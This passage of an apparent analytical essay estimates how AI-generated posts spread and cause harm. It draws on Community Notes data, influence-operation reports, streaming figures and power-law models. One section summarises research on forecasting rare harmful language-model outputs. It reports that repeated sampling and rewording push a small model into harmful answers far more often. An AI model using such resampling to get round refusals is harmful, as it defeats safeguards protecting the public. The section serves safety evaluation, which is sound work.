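### The posts that nobody flagged

Both data sets contain only posts that somebody noticed and thought worth a note. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied averaged 1,404 reposts, and hardly any cascade in the older Twitter data was that large. Posts that almost nobody saw are missing, and cheap tools may produce a great many of them.

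Including posts without notes could even reverse the conclusion. Suppose one misleading human-made post in 1,000 receives a note, compared with one misleading AI-generated post in 10,000. Even if the AI-generated posts with notes average 40 percent more views, posts with notes would contribute only about a seventh as many views per AI-generated upload as per human-made upload. The studies show that *visible* misleading posts spread somewhat more when they are AI-generated, but we can't infer that a new AI-generated post has a better chance of spreading than any other.

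The 1.56 is also harder to interpret because more visible posts are more likely to get notes. Suppose users write notes only about posts above some fixed size u. Under a power law, the sizes of posts above u follow (x/u)^(−α) regardless of their group's scale. A shifted tail would then add more AI-generated images to the sample without making them larger than the others, and the virality share would be 1. AI-generated images would need an α of about 1.26 to reach 1.56 under this rule.

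The difference could also come from the note writers. If they tend to overlook an AI-generated image until it has 37 percent more engagement than a miscaptioned one would need, the virality share would be 1.56 even if the two kinds of image spread identically. This is plausible because AI-generated posts in CONVEX had fewer notes each and received their first note about two hours later than miscaptioned posts did.

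| What might produce the 1.56 | Excess of AI images among noted posts, at 100 times the top-1% size | Excess among all posts on X |
|---|---|---|
| AI images get 37% more engagement, and users write notes regardless of size | 1.56 times | 1.56 times at every large size |
| AI images have α = 1.26, and users write notes only above a fixed size | about 3 times | grows by more than a third with each tenfold increase in size |
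| AI images spread like others, but users notice them later | 1.56 times | none |

The explanation is probably a mixture of these. Estimating α separately for each group would help to tell them apart, because a fixed cut-off doesn't change the slope of the tail above it, even if the cut-off differs between the groups. With the Hill estimator, separating an α of 1.26 from one of 1.4 by two standard errors takes about 360 AI-generated posts above the threshold. The top 1 percent of images in CONVEX contains at most 170 such posts, so an analyst would have to use a lower threshold, such as the top 5 percent, and check that the power law holds from there. The data set is public, so anyone could try this.

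Two further gaps are harder to close. Chrysidis and colleagues could not retrieve deleted posts or posts from suspended accounts, which are also missing from the TikTok samples. A post also counts as AI-generated only if somebody recognized it as such, which leaves out the most convincing fakes. RINE, one of the image detectors that the researchers tested, caught 75 percent of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025. If users also find newer images harder to recognize, recent samples miss a growing share of realistic AI-generated posts.

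### Search results and election posts

Two other studies don't use Community Notes, but neither compares how AI-generated and other posts spread across a whole platform. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research group AI Forensics, covers the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump, from searches run in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Two people coded each post by eye. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, compared with fewer than 5 percent on Instagram.

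AI-generated videos made up a quarter of the top results, but judging whether they did better than other videos would require knowing their share of all uploads with those hashtags. They would be overrepresented by a factor of 2.5 if that share were 10 percent, but underrepresented if it were 40 percent. The figures also varied by topic. In the second round of searches in Poland, AI imagery appeared in under 3 percent of results for health and 38 percent of results for the pope.

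TikTok users shared AI-generated videos in the search results about 15 percent more often than other videos there. This is close to the 16 or 17 percent gap in reposts on X, although TikTok's share button mostly sends a link to a friend. The sample again contains only videos that TikTok chose to display. Stanusch and colleagues found no strong relation between whether a video was AI-generated and its position in the results.

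Of 140 different AI-generated TikTok videos, 121 came from what the researchers call "agentic AI accounts", meaning accounts whose ten latest posts all consist of AI-generated imagery. The researchers infer from this pattern that the accounts are partly or fully automated. The large share of videos from these accounts is the study's most useful finding for a forecaster, because outsiders can easily identify the accounts, which makes it practical to forecast them as a group.

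In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied Kuaishou, analyzed 24.7 million posts from July to September 2024 about the US presidential election. They classified about 12 percent of the images and 1.4 percent of the texts as AI-generated. About 10 percent of the users who shared AI-generated images shared 80 percent of them, and about 3 percent of the users who shared AI-generated texts shared 80 percent of those. The paper notes that fake news in the 2016 election was more concentrated, with 0.1 percent of users sharing about 80 percent of it.

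These figures describe who posts the material, not how far each post travels, so a user who posts 500 AI images that nobody sees counts heavily in them. The 1.4 percent for text is also sensitive to detector errors. The detector scored well on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI texts, but if it wrongly flagged even 1 percent of human posts in the real data, most of the texts it labeled as AI would be mistakes. The same error rate would affect the 12 percent for images much less.

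Chen and colleagues considered audience when they identified "superspreaders", accounts with many AI-generated posts that each drew many retweets. These accounts were more likely than other sharers to show signs of automation and to pay for X Premium, which gives priority in replies and searches. Among superspreaders of AI images, 83 percent had Premium. Some of their reach may therefore come from paid visibility rather than from the images themselves.

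### Influence operations

Covert influence operations are a useful test because their operators want a large audience and many now use AI to write posts. *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings in 2020 and written by Ben Nimmo, then at the social media analysis firm Graphika, proposed six categories for comparing the impact of these operations. A Category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform, and a Category 2 operation spreads either to more platforms or to more communities, but not both. Category 3 covers several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 begins when mainstream media pick up the material. In Category 5, influential people amplify the message, and Category 6 involves a policy response or a call to violence.

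In an early report, OpenAI rated no operation above Category 2 and found that none attracted much real engagement, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has since published four reports in 2026 with a wider range of outcomes: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October. The rating for the October operation below comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

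| Operation | Category | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | 1 | Little or no engagement on most posts |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | 3, lower end | Few views on typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| "Fish Food" (Russia) | 3, top end | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers; one tweet above 150,000 views |
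| "No Bell" (Russia) | 4, lower end | About 3,000 followers on its largest Facebook page known to OpenAI; articles on African news sites |
| "Trolling Stone" (several countries, aimed at Argentina) | 4, lower end | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts; articles on Argentine news sites |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia, aimed at Latin America) | 5 | Operators reported that news outlets repeated their false stories |

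A Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, did worse on social media than most of these. OpenAI's model refused to help plan it, and the operators apparently went ahead without its help. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

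"Fish Food" is close to an experiment. Its operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the tweets. This is weak evidence, because there were only six tweets, their wording differed, and OpenAI had no human-written tweets from the same accounts for comparison. Still, the result agrees with the older Twitter studies, in which an author's audience and record predicted reach much better than content did.

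The operations in Category 4 reached that rating by placing articles in news outlets, while their social media posts spread little. "Dark Clark", the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted, is a stronger example, because its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. They ran a fake research center whose staff in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the center published seems to have been original research by these employees. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but the operation's high rating is still weak evidence about how AI-generated posts spread. An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report placed almost 100 articles under false bylines, also through editors rather than social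 media feeds.

These ratings are hard to turn into a tail estimate. The Breakout Scale counts platforms, communities and types of amplifier, so an article on a small regional news site can be rated higher than a tweet that 150,000 people saw. Brookings presents the scale as a way to assess an operation without measuring changes in people's behavior, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it is better suited to operations that seek virality than to those with other aims. OpenAI can report only on operations that used its models and that it caught, so the seven rated campaigns can't be used to estimate how often such operations succeed.

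These cases suggest that forecasters should count how often large accounts and editors pick up AI-generated material. As with Operation Overload's one successful video, the size of the audience depended on whether a large account or a news outlet carried the material. A record of these pickups would be shorter and easier to keep than a count of the AI-generated posts in a campaign, and probably more informative, since the number of posts is a poor guide to audience size.

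## How does the risk grow when the volume of content grows?

In the simplest case, posts spread independently and extra posts have the same distribution of cascade sizes as earlier ones. The expected number of cascades above any size then grows in proportion to N, the number of posts. Ten times the posts bring, on average, ten times as many cascades above 1,000 and above a million. The largest cascade grows more slowly. Under a power law, its typical size is proportional to N^(1/α), so at α = 1.4 ten times the volume makes it about five times bigger.

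About one in 100,000 of the Twitter cascades from 2011 and 2012 reached 1,000 posts, and α was about 1.4. The table applies that rate to a billion original posts and shows how the counts change with other tails, including the lognormal curve that fits the same Twitter data.

| Cascade size (posts) | α = 1.2 | α = 1.4 | α = 1.6 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
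| 10,000 | 630 | 400 | 250 | 220 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Researchers have observed repost cascades of the sizes in the first two rows. The last two rows are extrapolation, because the largest cascade in the sample of Węgrzycki and colleagues had about 70,000 participants. If the billion posts appear over one year, the last row works out to five cascades above a million every two years at α = 1.2, one every six years at α = 1.6, and less than one every 50 years under the lognormal. The largest cascade also grows less with volume under the lognormal. Going from one billion posts to ten billion makes it about three times bigger instead of five.

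The chance of at least one giant cascade rises with volume but levels off as it approaches 100 percent. At α = 1.4, the chance of a cascade above a million is 6 percent with 100 million posts, 47 percent with a billion and more than 99 percent with ten billion. As volume grows, a forecaster's main task shifts from estimating whether such a cascade will happen to estimating how many there will be.

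Total reach also grows in proportion to N on average, as long as α is above 1. The total for a typical stream can grow faster, because a larger stream is more likely to include very large cascades. In the earlier example with α = 1.1, going from a thousand posts to a million raises the typical average from 51 to 79 views per post, so the total grows about 1,500-fold. Scaling up the results of a small pilot campaign in proportion to N will therefore tend to underestimate total reach.

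### New posts displace old ones

Posts compete for the same viewers, so they are not independent. Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012), in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, found that the average Twitter user spread attention over a roughly constant variety of hashtags, however many were in circulation. In their model, where every meme had the same appeal, limited attention and the structure of the follower network were enough to make a few memes hugely popular.

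A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that total attention is fixed and that every post shrinks by the same factor as uploads grow. If A is the number of AI-generated posts and H the number of other posts, each post's reach is proportional to 1/(A + H), and the number of AI-generated posts above a large size is proportional to

A × (A + H)^(−α).

The table shows what happens at α = 1.4 when AI uploads grow tenfold and other uploads stay the same.

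| Effect of ten times as many AI posts | Independent posts | Fixed attention, AI starts at 10% of uploads | Fixed attention, AI starts at 50% of uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total views of AI posts | × 10 | × 5.3 | × 1.8 |
| Number of AI posts above a large size | × 10 | × 4.1 | × 0.9 |
| Size of the largest AI post | × 5.2 | × 2.7 | × 0.9 |

If total attention is fixed, the number of very large AI-generated posts peaks when AI's share of uploads reaches 1/α, or 71 percent. Beyond that share, additional AI uploads mostly take views from other AI-generated posts.

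When volume grows, real feeds probably don't shrink every post's audience equally. A recommendation system tests a new video on a small audience and drops it if few people watch, so most extra uploads may compete with other weak uploads and have little effect on the hits. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found a similar pattern on Twitter. The peak popularity of top hashtags stayed roughly constant over the years, but a hashtag's average stay in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. They attribute the change mainly to faster production and consumption of content. Because the list always has 50 places, the shorter stay means that about 50% more hashtags passed through it each day. Extra volume may therefore bring more hits of the usual size, each lasting a shorter time.

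### Copies and shared shocks

Many AI-generated uploads are near-copies of a clip that has already done well. If copies rose and fell together, the expected number of large cascades would stay the same, but the yearly count would vary much more. For example, if the 16 cascades above 100,000 in the first table are independent, a year with none is practically impossible. If they instead come in sets of eight copies, with two sets a year on average, about one year in seven has none.

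In Cheng and colleagues' photo data, one or a few copies in each set collected most of the reshares, which suggests that copies rarely all succeed. Ten uploads of one clip are then closer to ten attempts at one large cascade than to ten chances at separate ones, so N should be somewhere between the number of uploads and the number of distinct clips.

One decision by a platform can remove a whole network of coordinated accounts or change the ranking of every post in a genre. Increasing the volume of content does not average out these shocks. If 1,600 large cascades are expected in a year and they occur independently, the actual count will typically be within 2.5 percent of the forecast. If platform decisions also shift the underlying rate up or down by 50 percent in a typical year, the error stays at about 50 percent however many posts there are. A forecast for a large volume of content can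 look precise only because it omits these shocks.

### Supply and attention on real platforms

Music services publish the clearest figures on both how much AI-generated content is uploaded and how much of it is played. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams. On Apple Music, more than a third of delivered tracks were fully AI-generated in April 2026, but they made up less than 0.5 percent of usage, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Apple reported in a letter to the industry a few weeks later that AI music made up significantly less than 1 percent of plays, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing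 to ‘keep music fair’*. AppleMagazine relays a Billboard report that 65 percent of AI-generated songs on Apple Music had never been played.

| | AI share of new supply | AI share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, 2026 | more than 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | more than a third | under 0.5% of usage |
| Spotify, late 2025 to May 2026 | more than 40% of weekly uploads | 0.3% of royalties |
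| English-language web articles, 2025 | about 50% | 14% of articles ranking in Google |
| TikTok search results, June 2025 | unknown | about 25% of top results |

The Spotify row comes from a University of Chicago study, which Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop* summarizes. These pairs exaggerate the gap because the upload share describes new tracks, while listeners choose from a catalog that goes back decades. AI-generated tracks were only about 5.1 percent of Spotify's whole catalog, and they earned about a seventeenth of their proportional share of royalties. The comparison with uploads suggests a factor of more than 130. Royalties also understate listening a little, because tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays earn nothing, and nearly 93 percent of the AI-generated tracks were below that level.

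Enough of the AI-generated tracks still succeeded to reward mass uploading. About 0.27 percent of them, or 1,632 tracks, earned more than $1,000 between January and May 2026. At that rate, a producer would need around 370 tracks on average to get one that earns this much, and making that many costs very little with current tools.

Low listening partly reflects how streaming services treat the tracks. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the small share of streams to its policy of keeping detected AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer sells its detection tool to other companies, so it has an interest in that explanation. The Ankler reported in August 2026 that Spotify had recently promised a similar exclusion, so that policy probably had little effect on the royalty figures from earlier in the year, which were low anyway.

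Most streams of AI-generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent (up to 85 percent, compared with 8 percent across the whole catalog). If that rate still holds, real listening to AI-generated tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Yet *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74 percent of streaming users believed they had none. AI-generated tracks can therefore reach many people while making up a small share of plays, and a forecaster needs to know whether harm depends on the share of plays or on the number of people exposed.

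For written articles, the marketing agency Graphite has measured both how many new articles are AI-written and how often such articles appear in search results and chatbot citations. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles from a public web archive. The share of new articles that were mostly AI-written rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to 49.6 percent in early 2025, and was 49.9 percent in early 2026. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined Google results for 31,493 keywords in June 2025. It classified as AI-generated 14 percent of the ranking articles, only 7 percent of those in first place, and 18 percent of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity.

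The search figures may even be too high, because Graphite measured a false positive rate of 4.2 percent for the study's detector. If the detector makes errors at the same rate on these articles, correcting for false positives lowers the 14 percent to about 10 and the 7 percent to about 3. On the other hand, Google also ranks articles from before ChatGPT, which lower the AI share as old songs do in a music catalog. The drop toward first place doesn't depend on the comparison with published articles, and it is the opposite of the pattern on X, where AI-generated images were overrepresented among the top posts.

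Among the media in the table, AI has the largest measured share of attention in short video, at about a quarter of the TikTok search results that Stanusch and colleagues coded. The most important missing number for the forecast is AI's share of uploads under the same hashtags, because an unknown account can reach millions most easily through short-video feeds.

### Does demand limit the effect of supply?

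Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. On quantity, they argue that misinformation was already abundant and easy to find before the new tools existed. Most people see little of it, and a small, very active minority consumes most of it because it fits what they already believe. Those people could already get as much as they wanted, so extra supply mostly goes unseen.

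The best evidence for this view is that fake news had a small audience to begin with. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, estimated that it made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet. The music and search figures also support this view, as does the plateau in the share of articles written by AI. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing that share because the articles did badly in search. If so, weak demand eventually limits supply too.

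Those who expect volume to matter point first to the cost of producing content. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of topics, and survey participants found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is good evidence that AI lets an operator produce more without losing quality, but the study did not show that the site's audience grew. Commercial producers provide stronger evidence about audiences, since the 26 YouTube channels that DFRLab traced collected 1.8 billion views. Probably few of those viewers were looking for AI-generated war footage in particular.

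Deezer's figures over time could support either side. In November 2025 the company reported that about 50,000 AI tracks were uploaded a day and that AI tracks accounted for 0.5 percent of streams. Since then, uploads have grown 1.8 times and the share of streams two to six times. Attention seems to have kept pace with supply, but most of those streams were fraudulent, so the rise may come from bots.

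Much of the disagreement depends on whether people choose the content or a feed chooses it for them. Someone who searches for a song, an article or a rumor already wants it, so extra supply has little effect. Someone scrolling a video feed isn't looking for anything in particular, so a large pool of cheaply made clips gives the algorithm more candidates to try. The demand argument is therefore convincing for music, search and partisan news sites, but weaker for short video, which the evidence behind it barely covered.

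The fixed-attention argument is also mainly about average consumption. A fixed total of attention limits how much AI-generated content people see, but one clip can still take an unusually large part of that total. Suppose a stream of a billion AI-generated posts, with 16 cascades above 100,000, grows tenfold. If cascade sizes don't depend on volume, the forecast is 160 such cascades. If total attention is fixed, the forecast is about 65 if AI began as a tenth of all uploads, and about 15 if it began as half. Until someone measures how attention responds to volume on a feed, a forecast should report the whole range from 15 to 160.

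### Rare outputs from language models

AI developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to users who send billions, so a harmful answer too rare to appear in testing may appear every day after release. If each of a million daily queries has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give one such answer a day on average, with a 63 percent chance of at least one on any given day.

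Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast these events from small tests. For each test query they estimate p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which may be well above zero even if the model usually refuses. They then want the value of p that one query in n exceeds, just as the earlier calculations used the size that one post in n exceeds. To extrapolate, they convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line:

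log(1/n) = aψ + b.

The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to larger n. It is related to the extreme-value methods for cascades but uses a different limiting curve.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about dangerous substances. With 900 test queries, 86 percent of forecasts for 90,000 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, forecasts of the riskiest query's probability came that close 72 percent of the time. The average miss was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A lognormal fitted to all the scores did worse, with an average miss of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method. As with cascades, a curve fitted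 to ordinary cases predicted the extreme ones poorly.

A more realistic test examined complete answers from a newer model. The forecasts predicted whether the riskiest query would produce harmful answers more than half the time, and they were right in 75 percent of cases. All the tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the small and large sets of queries came from the same source. Real users change their questions when a model refuses, and the method does not account for that.

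Estimating p by brute force takes many samples when p is tiny. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The method samples answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. A harmful answer that the original is a thousand times less likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer. The weighted estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

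Repeated sampling changed which models looked safe. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of harmful test questions when asked once, but to 74 percent of them at least once over 10,000 attempts. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case in the rest, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy because they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same question could fall in both parts. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on small open models in single exchanges.

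These forecasts concern the chance that a post is harmful, an earlier step in how posts lead to damage. If one output in 10,000 is harmful and one post in 100,000 reaches 1,000 reposts, and the two are unrelated, a billion posts should include one harmful post that reaches 1,000 reposts. But people choose what to post. Someone who wants a harmful video can keep asking until the model produces one and upload only that, so the share of harmful posts can be far higher than the share of harmful outputs.

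## When does wide reach turn into harm?

A forecast of large cascades is a forecast of harm only if large cascades cause most of the harm. The simplest assumption is that every view does the same harm on average, so large cascades' share of the harm equals their share of views. The table gives that share for the earlier power law with a minimum of 10 views.

| Share of total harm from posts with | α = 1.4 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.05 |
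|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 views | 84% | 60% | 21% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 views | 13% | 24% | 16% |
| more than 100,000 views | 2.5% | 16% | 63% |

Posts above 100,000 views cause most of the harm when the tail exponent α is 1.05, but so little when α is 1.4 that a forecaster could miss every one of them and still get the total nearly right.

Real feeds don't follow one power law down to 10 views, so α alone can't determine how concentrated views are. On Kuaishou, the top 0.1 percent of videos received most of the views, but that group contained about 248,000 videos. If the tail keeps the slope it has within that group (α of about 1.7), the 7,000 videos with more than 5 million views received about 13 percent of all views, and the most-watched video received well under 1 percent. Facebook's views are spread even more widely. Its 20 most-viewed posts in the United States in early 2023 had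 776 million views together, or 0.04 percent of the views in that quarter, according to company figures cited in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024).

If harm is proportional to reach, popular posts together may cause most of it, but the few largest probably don't. Those few can cause most of the harm only if a view of one does more harm than a view of a small post.

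### Harm that rises faster than reach

If harm grows as reach to the power γ, doubling the audience doubles the harm when γ = 1 and multiplies it by about 2.8 when γ = 1.5. With γ = 1.5, a post with 100 times the audience does 1,000 times the harm, or ten times as much per view.

The tail index of harm follows in one step. Harm exceeds h when reach exceeds h^(1/γ), so

P(harm above h) ∝ (h^(1/γ))^(−α) = h^(−α/γ).

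The tail index of harm is therefore α/γ. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the same rule for any power of a heavy-tailed quantity. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026), an economics paper, proves that the relation only needs to resemble a power function at very large values. How harm behaves in posts that a few hundred people see therefore doesn't affect the tail.

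With α = 1.4 and γ = 1.5, the index of harm is 0.93, so average harm per post is infinite unless reach is capped. The next table shows the average with a cap of 300 million views and with a cap of 8 billion.

| γ | Tail index of harm | Share of harm from posts above a million views | Increase in average harm with the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 0.1% | almost none |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.9% | almost none |
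| 1.2 | 1.17 | 7.5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 57% | 47% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 98% | sevenfold |

In this example, only one post in ten million passes a million views. Those posts account for little of the total harm at γ = 1, but more than half of it at γ = 1.5. Whether to worry mainly about rare cascades therefore depends on γ at least as much as on α.

A high γ also makes errors in α matter more. If γ = 1.5 and the forecaster thinks α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.6, the average harm per post is about six times what the midpoint of 1.4 implies, because harm rises far more at 1.2 than it falls at 1.6. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (2016) covers the general case. When a bounded quantity has a tail index well below 1, its average responds so unevenly to the index that a single best estimate of the index gives an average that is far too low. The paper recommends including uncertainty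 about the index in the calculation.

There seem to be no published estimates of γ for online posts. γ should be above 1 when people react to each other as well as to the post. A rumor about a bank does little damage if a thousand scattered customers believe it, but it can cause a run if most customers believe it, or merely expect others to. News coverage has a similar effect, since editors pick up a false story once it has spread widely.

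For persuasion, γ is probably closer to 1 or below it. Some views of a very popular clip are repeat views, and earlier experiments found that a second exposure to the same message usually adds less than the first. To measure this, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, showed survey respondents a short article for or against legalizing marijuana in one or both of two waves a week apart, starting with 7,393 people. The effect of a single article could last a week. The researchers could not tell whether two articles did more than one, and they calculated that a survey able to detect the difference would need an unrealistic number of respondents. Assuming that γ is 1 for persuasion is a reasonable guess, but it probably won't be confirmed or ruled out soon.

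### When reach and harm per view both vary

Harm per view differs between posts, and its distribution may also be heavy-tailed. A post's total harm is its number of views multiplied by its harm per view. If the two are independent, their product usually has the same tail index as the heavier-tailed of them, so multiplying them doesn't make the tail much worse.

Total harm is reach times harm per view. An enormous product usually comes from one enormous factor and one ordinary one, because both are rarely enormous at once. Breiman's lemma, which *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) restates, makes this exact. If reach has tail index α, and harm per view is independent of reach and has a clearly thinner tail, then total harm also has tail index α. Harm per view changes only the level of the tail, multiplying it by the average of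 (harm per view)^α.

Differences in damage per view can still noticeably change the number of extremely harmful posts. Suppose one post in 100 does 50 times as much damage per view as the others. With α = 1.4, the number of posts above any very high level of harm is then 1.9 times what it would be if every post did the average damage per view, and about 70 percent of those posts come from the dangerous 1 percent. The expected total harm is the same in both cases because reach and damage per view are independent, so the average harm per post is the product of their averages.

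If harm per view has a heavier tail than view counts, the most harmful posts are mostly ones with ordinary audiences but extreme harm per view, and a list of the most-viewed posts would miss them.

It is doubtful that a post's reach and its harm per view are independent. *The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix* (2016) studies products of two heavy-tailed series, such as the returns of two shares. The tail index of the product can lie anywhere between α and α/2, and it is lowest when the same shocks drive both series. For posts, the tail index of harm would be as low as 0.7 if whatever makes a post spread also makes each view more damaging. The little evidence available doesn't suggest this. On X, AI-generated misleading posts spread somewhat further than other misleading posts, but a larger share of them were rated low in harmfulness.

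*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. The essay applies this argument to AI-generated propaganda too. If the argument is right, Breiman's lemma applies to persuasion, and a forecaster can estimate the tail index of harm from reach alone.

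### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) is the best attempt to measure both factors for the same set of posts, though it covers vaccine news and predates generative video. It defines a link's impact as exposure combined with persuasive effect, and estimates the two separately before joining them.

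VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans rated their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine falsehoods that fact-checkers had debunked. A single false post lowered that willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average, though some posts lowered it much more than others. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles, some of them true, that Facebook users had shared widely.

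A separate group rated the headlines for surprise, plausibility, familiarity, political slant and how harmful to health they made the vaccine look. Only the harm rating consistently predicted the effect. False headlines did more damage than true ones, but falsity no longer mattered once the researchers accounted for the harm rating. Whether the story came from a mainstream or a low-quality site also made no significant difference.

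The researchers then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that users had publicly shared more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021. According to Facebook's data, these links were viewed 2.7 billion times. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3 percent, while unflagged stories that made the vaccine look dangerous received hundreds of millions.

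According to a news report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, flagged links reduced vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged vaccine-skeptical links did. But their total effect was only 0.05 points per Facebook user, compared with 2.28 points for the unflagged links, a 46-fold difference. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, reached more than 50 million people, over a fifth of Facebook's US users. It had more than six times the views of all the flagged links combined. The story was accurate, but the headline left readers to infer a cause that nobody had established.

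The 8.7 million views of flagged links, spread over 233 million US users, come to 0.037 views each. At 1.5 points a view, that lowers intentions by about 0.056 points. The unflagged stories did less damage per view, so they needed more than 350 million views to lower intentions by 2.28 points. The *Tribune* headline was the largest single item, but it would then account for at most about a seventh of the exposure to such stories, and most of the damage came from the others.

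Allen and colleagues estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the skeptical content. A 2.3-point fall in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million lost intentions, so the estimate assumes that a little over half of them would have led to a vaccination.

Weighting each link by its views assumes that the tenth alarming headline a person sees does as much damage as the first, and the average user saw almost twelve vaccine links in those three months. If repeated exposure does less damage, 2.28 points is too high. But the data cover only links, not videos, photos or text posted directly on Facebook, so the researchers regard the total as a lower bound. Testing headlines instead of full articles is less of a weakness than it may seem, since MIT Sloan reports that more than 90 percent of people browsing social media read nothing beyond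 the headline.

A forecaster who had counted only the flagged links would have found about 2 percent of the harm. Forecasts for AI-generated content may have the same problem, because most of what we know about how misleading AI-generated posts spread comes from posts with Community Notes, which were flagged in much the same sense. These data may miss posts such as an AI-generated clip of a worried nurse, which can frighten people without making any false statement that a fact-checker could rate.

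### The other tail: the people who see the most

Budak and colleagues use "tail" to mean the people who saw the most false or extreme content, rather than the largest cascades. Exposure to this content is distributed across people just as unequally as size is across cascades.

About 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian influence accounts around the 2016 US election, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. The average user in the top 1 percent therefore saw roughly 230 times as much of this material as the average user outside it. On YouTube, 6.3 percent of users accounted for about 80 percent of the exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

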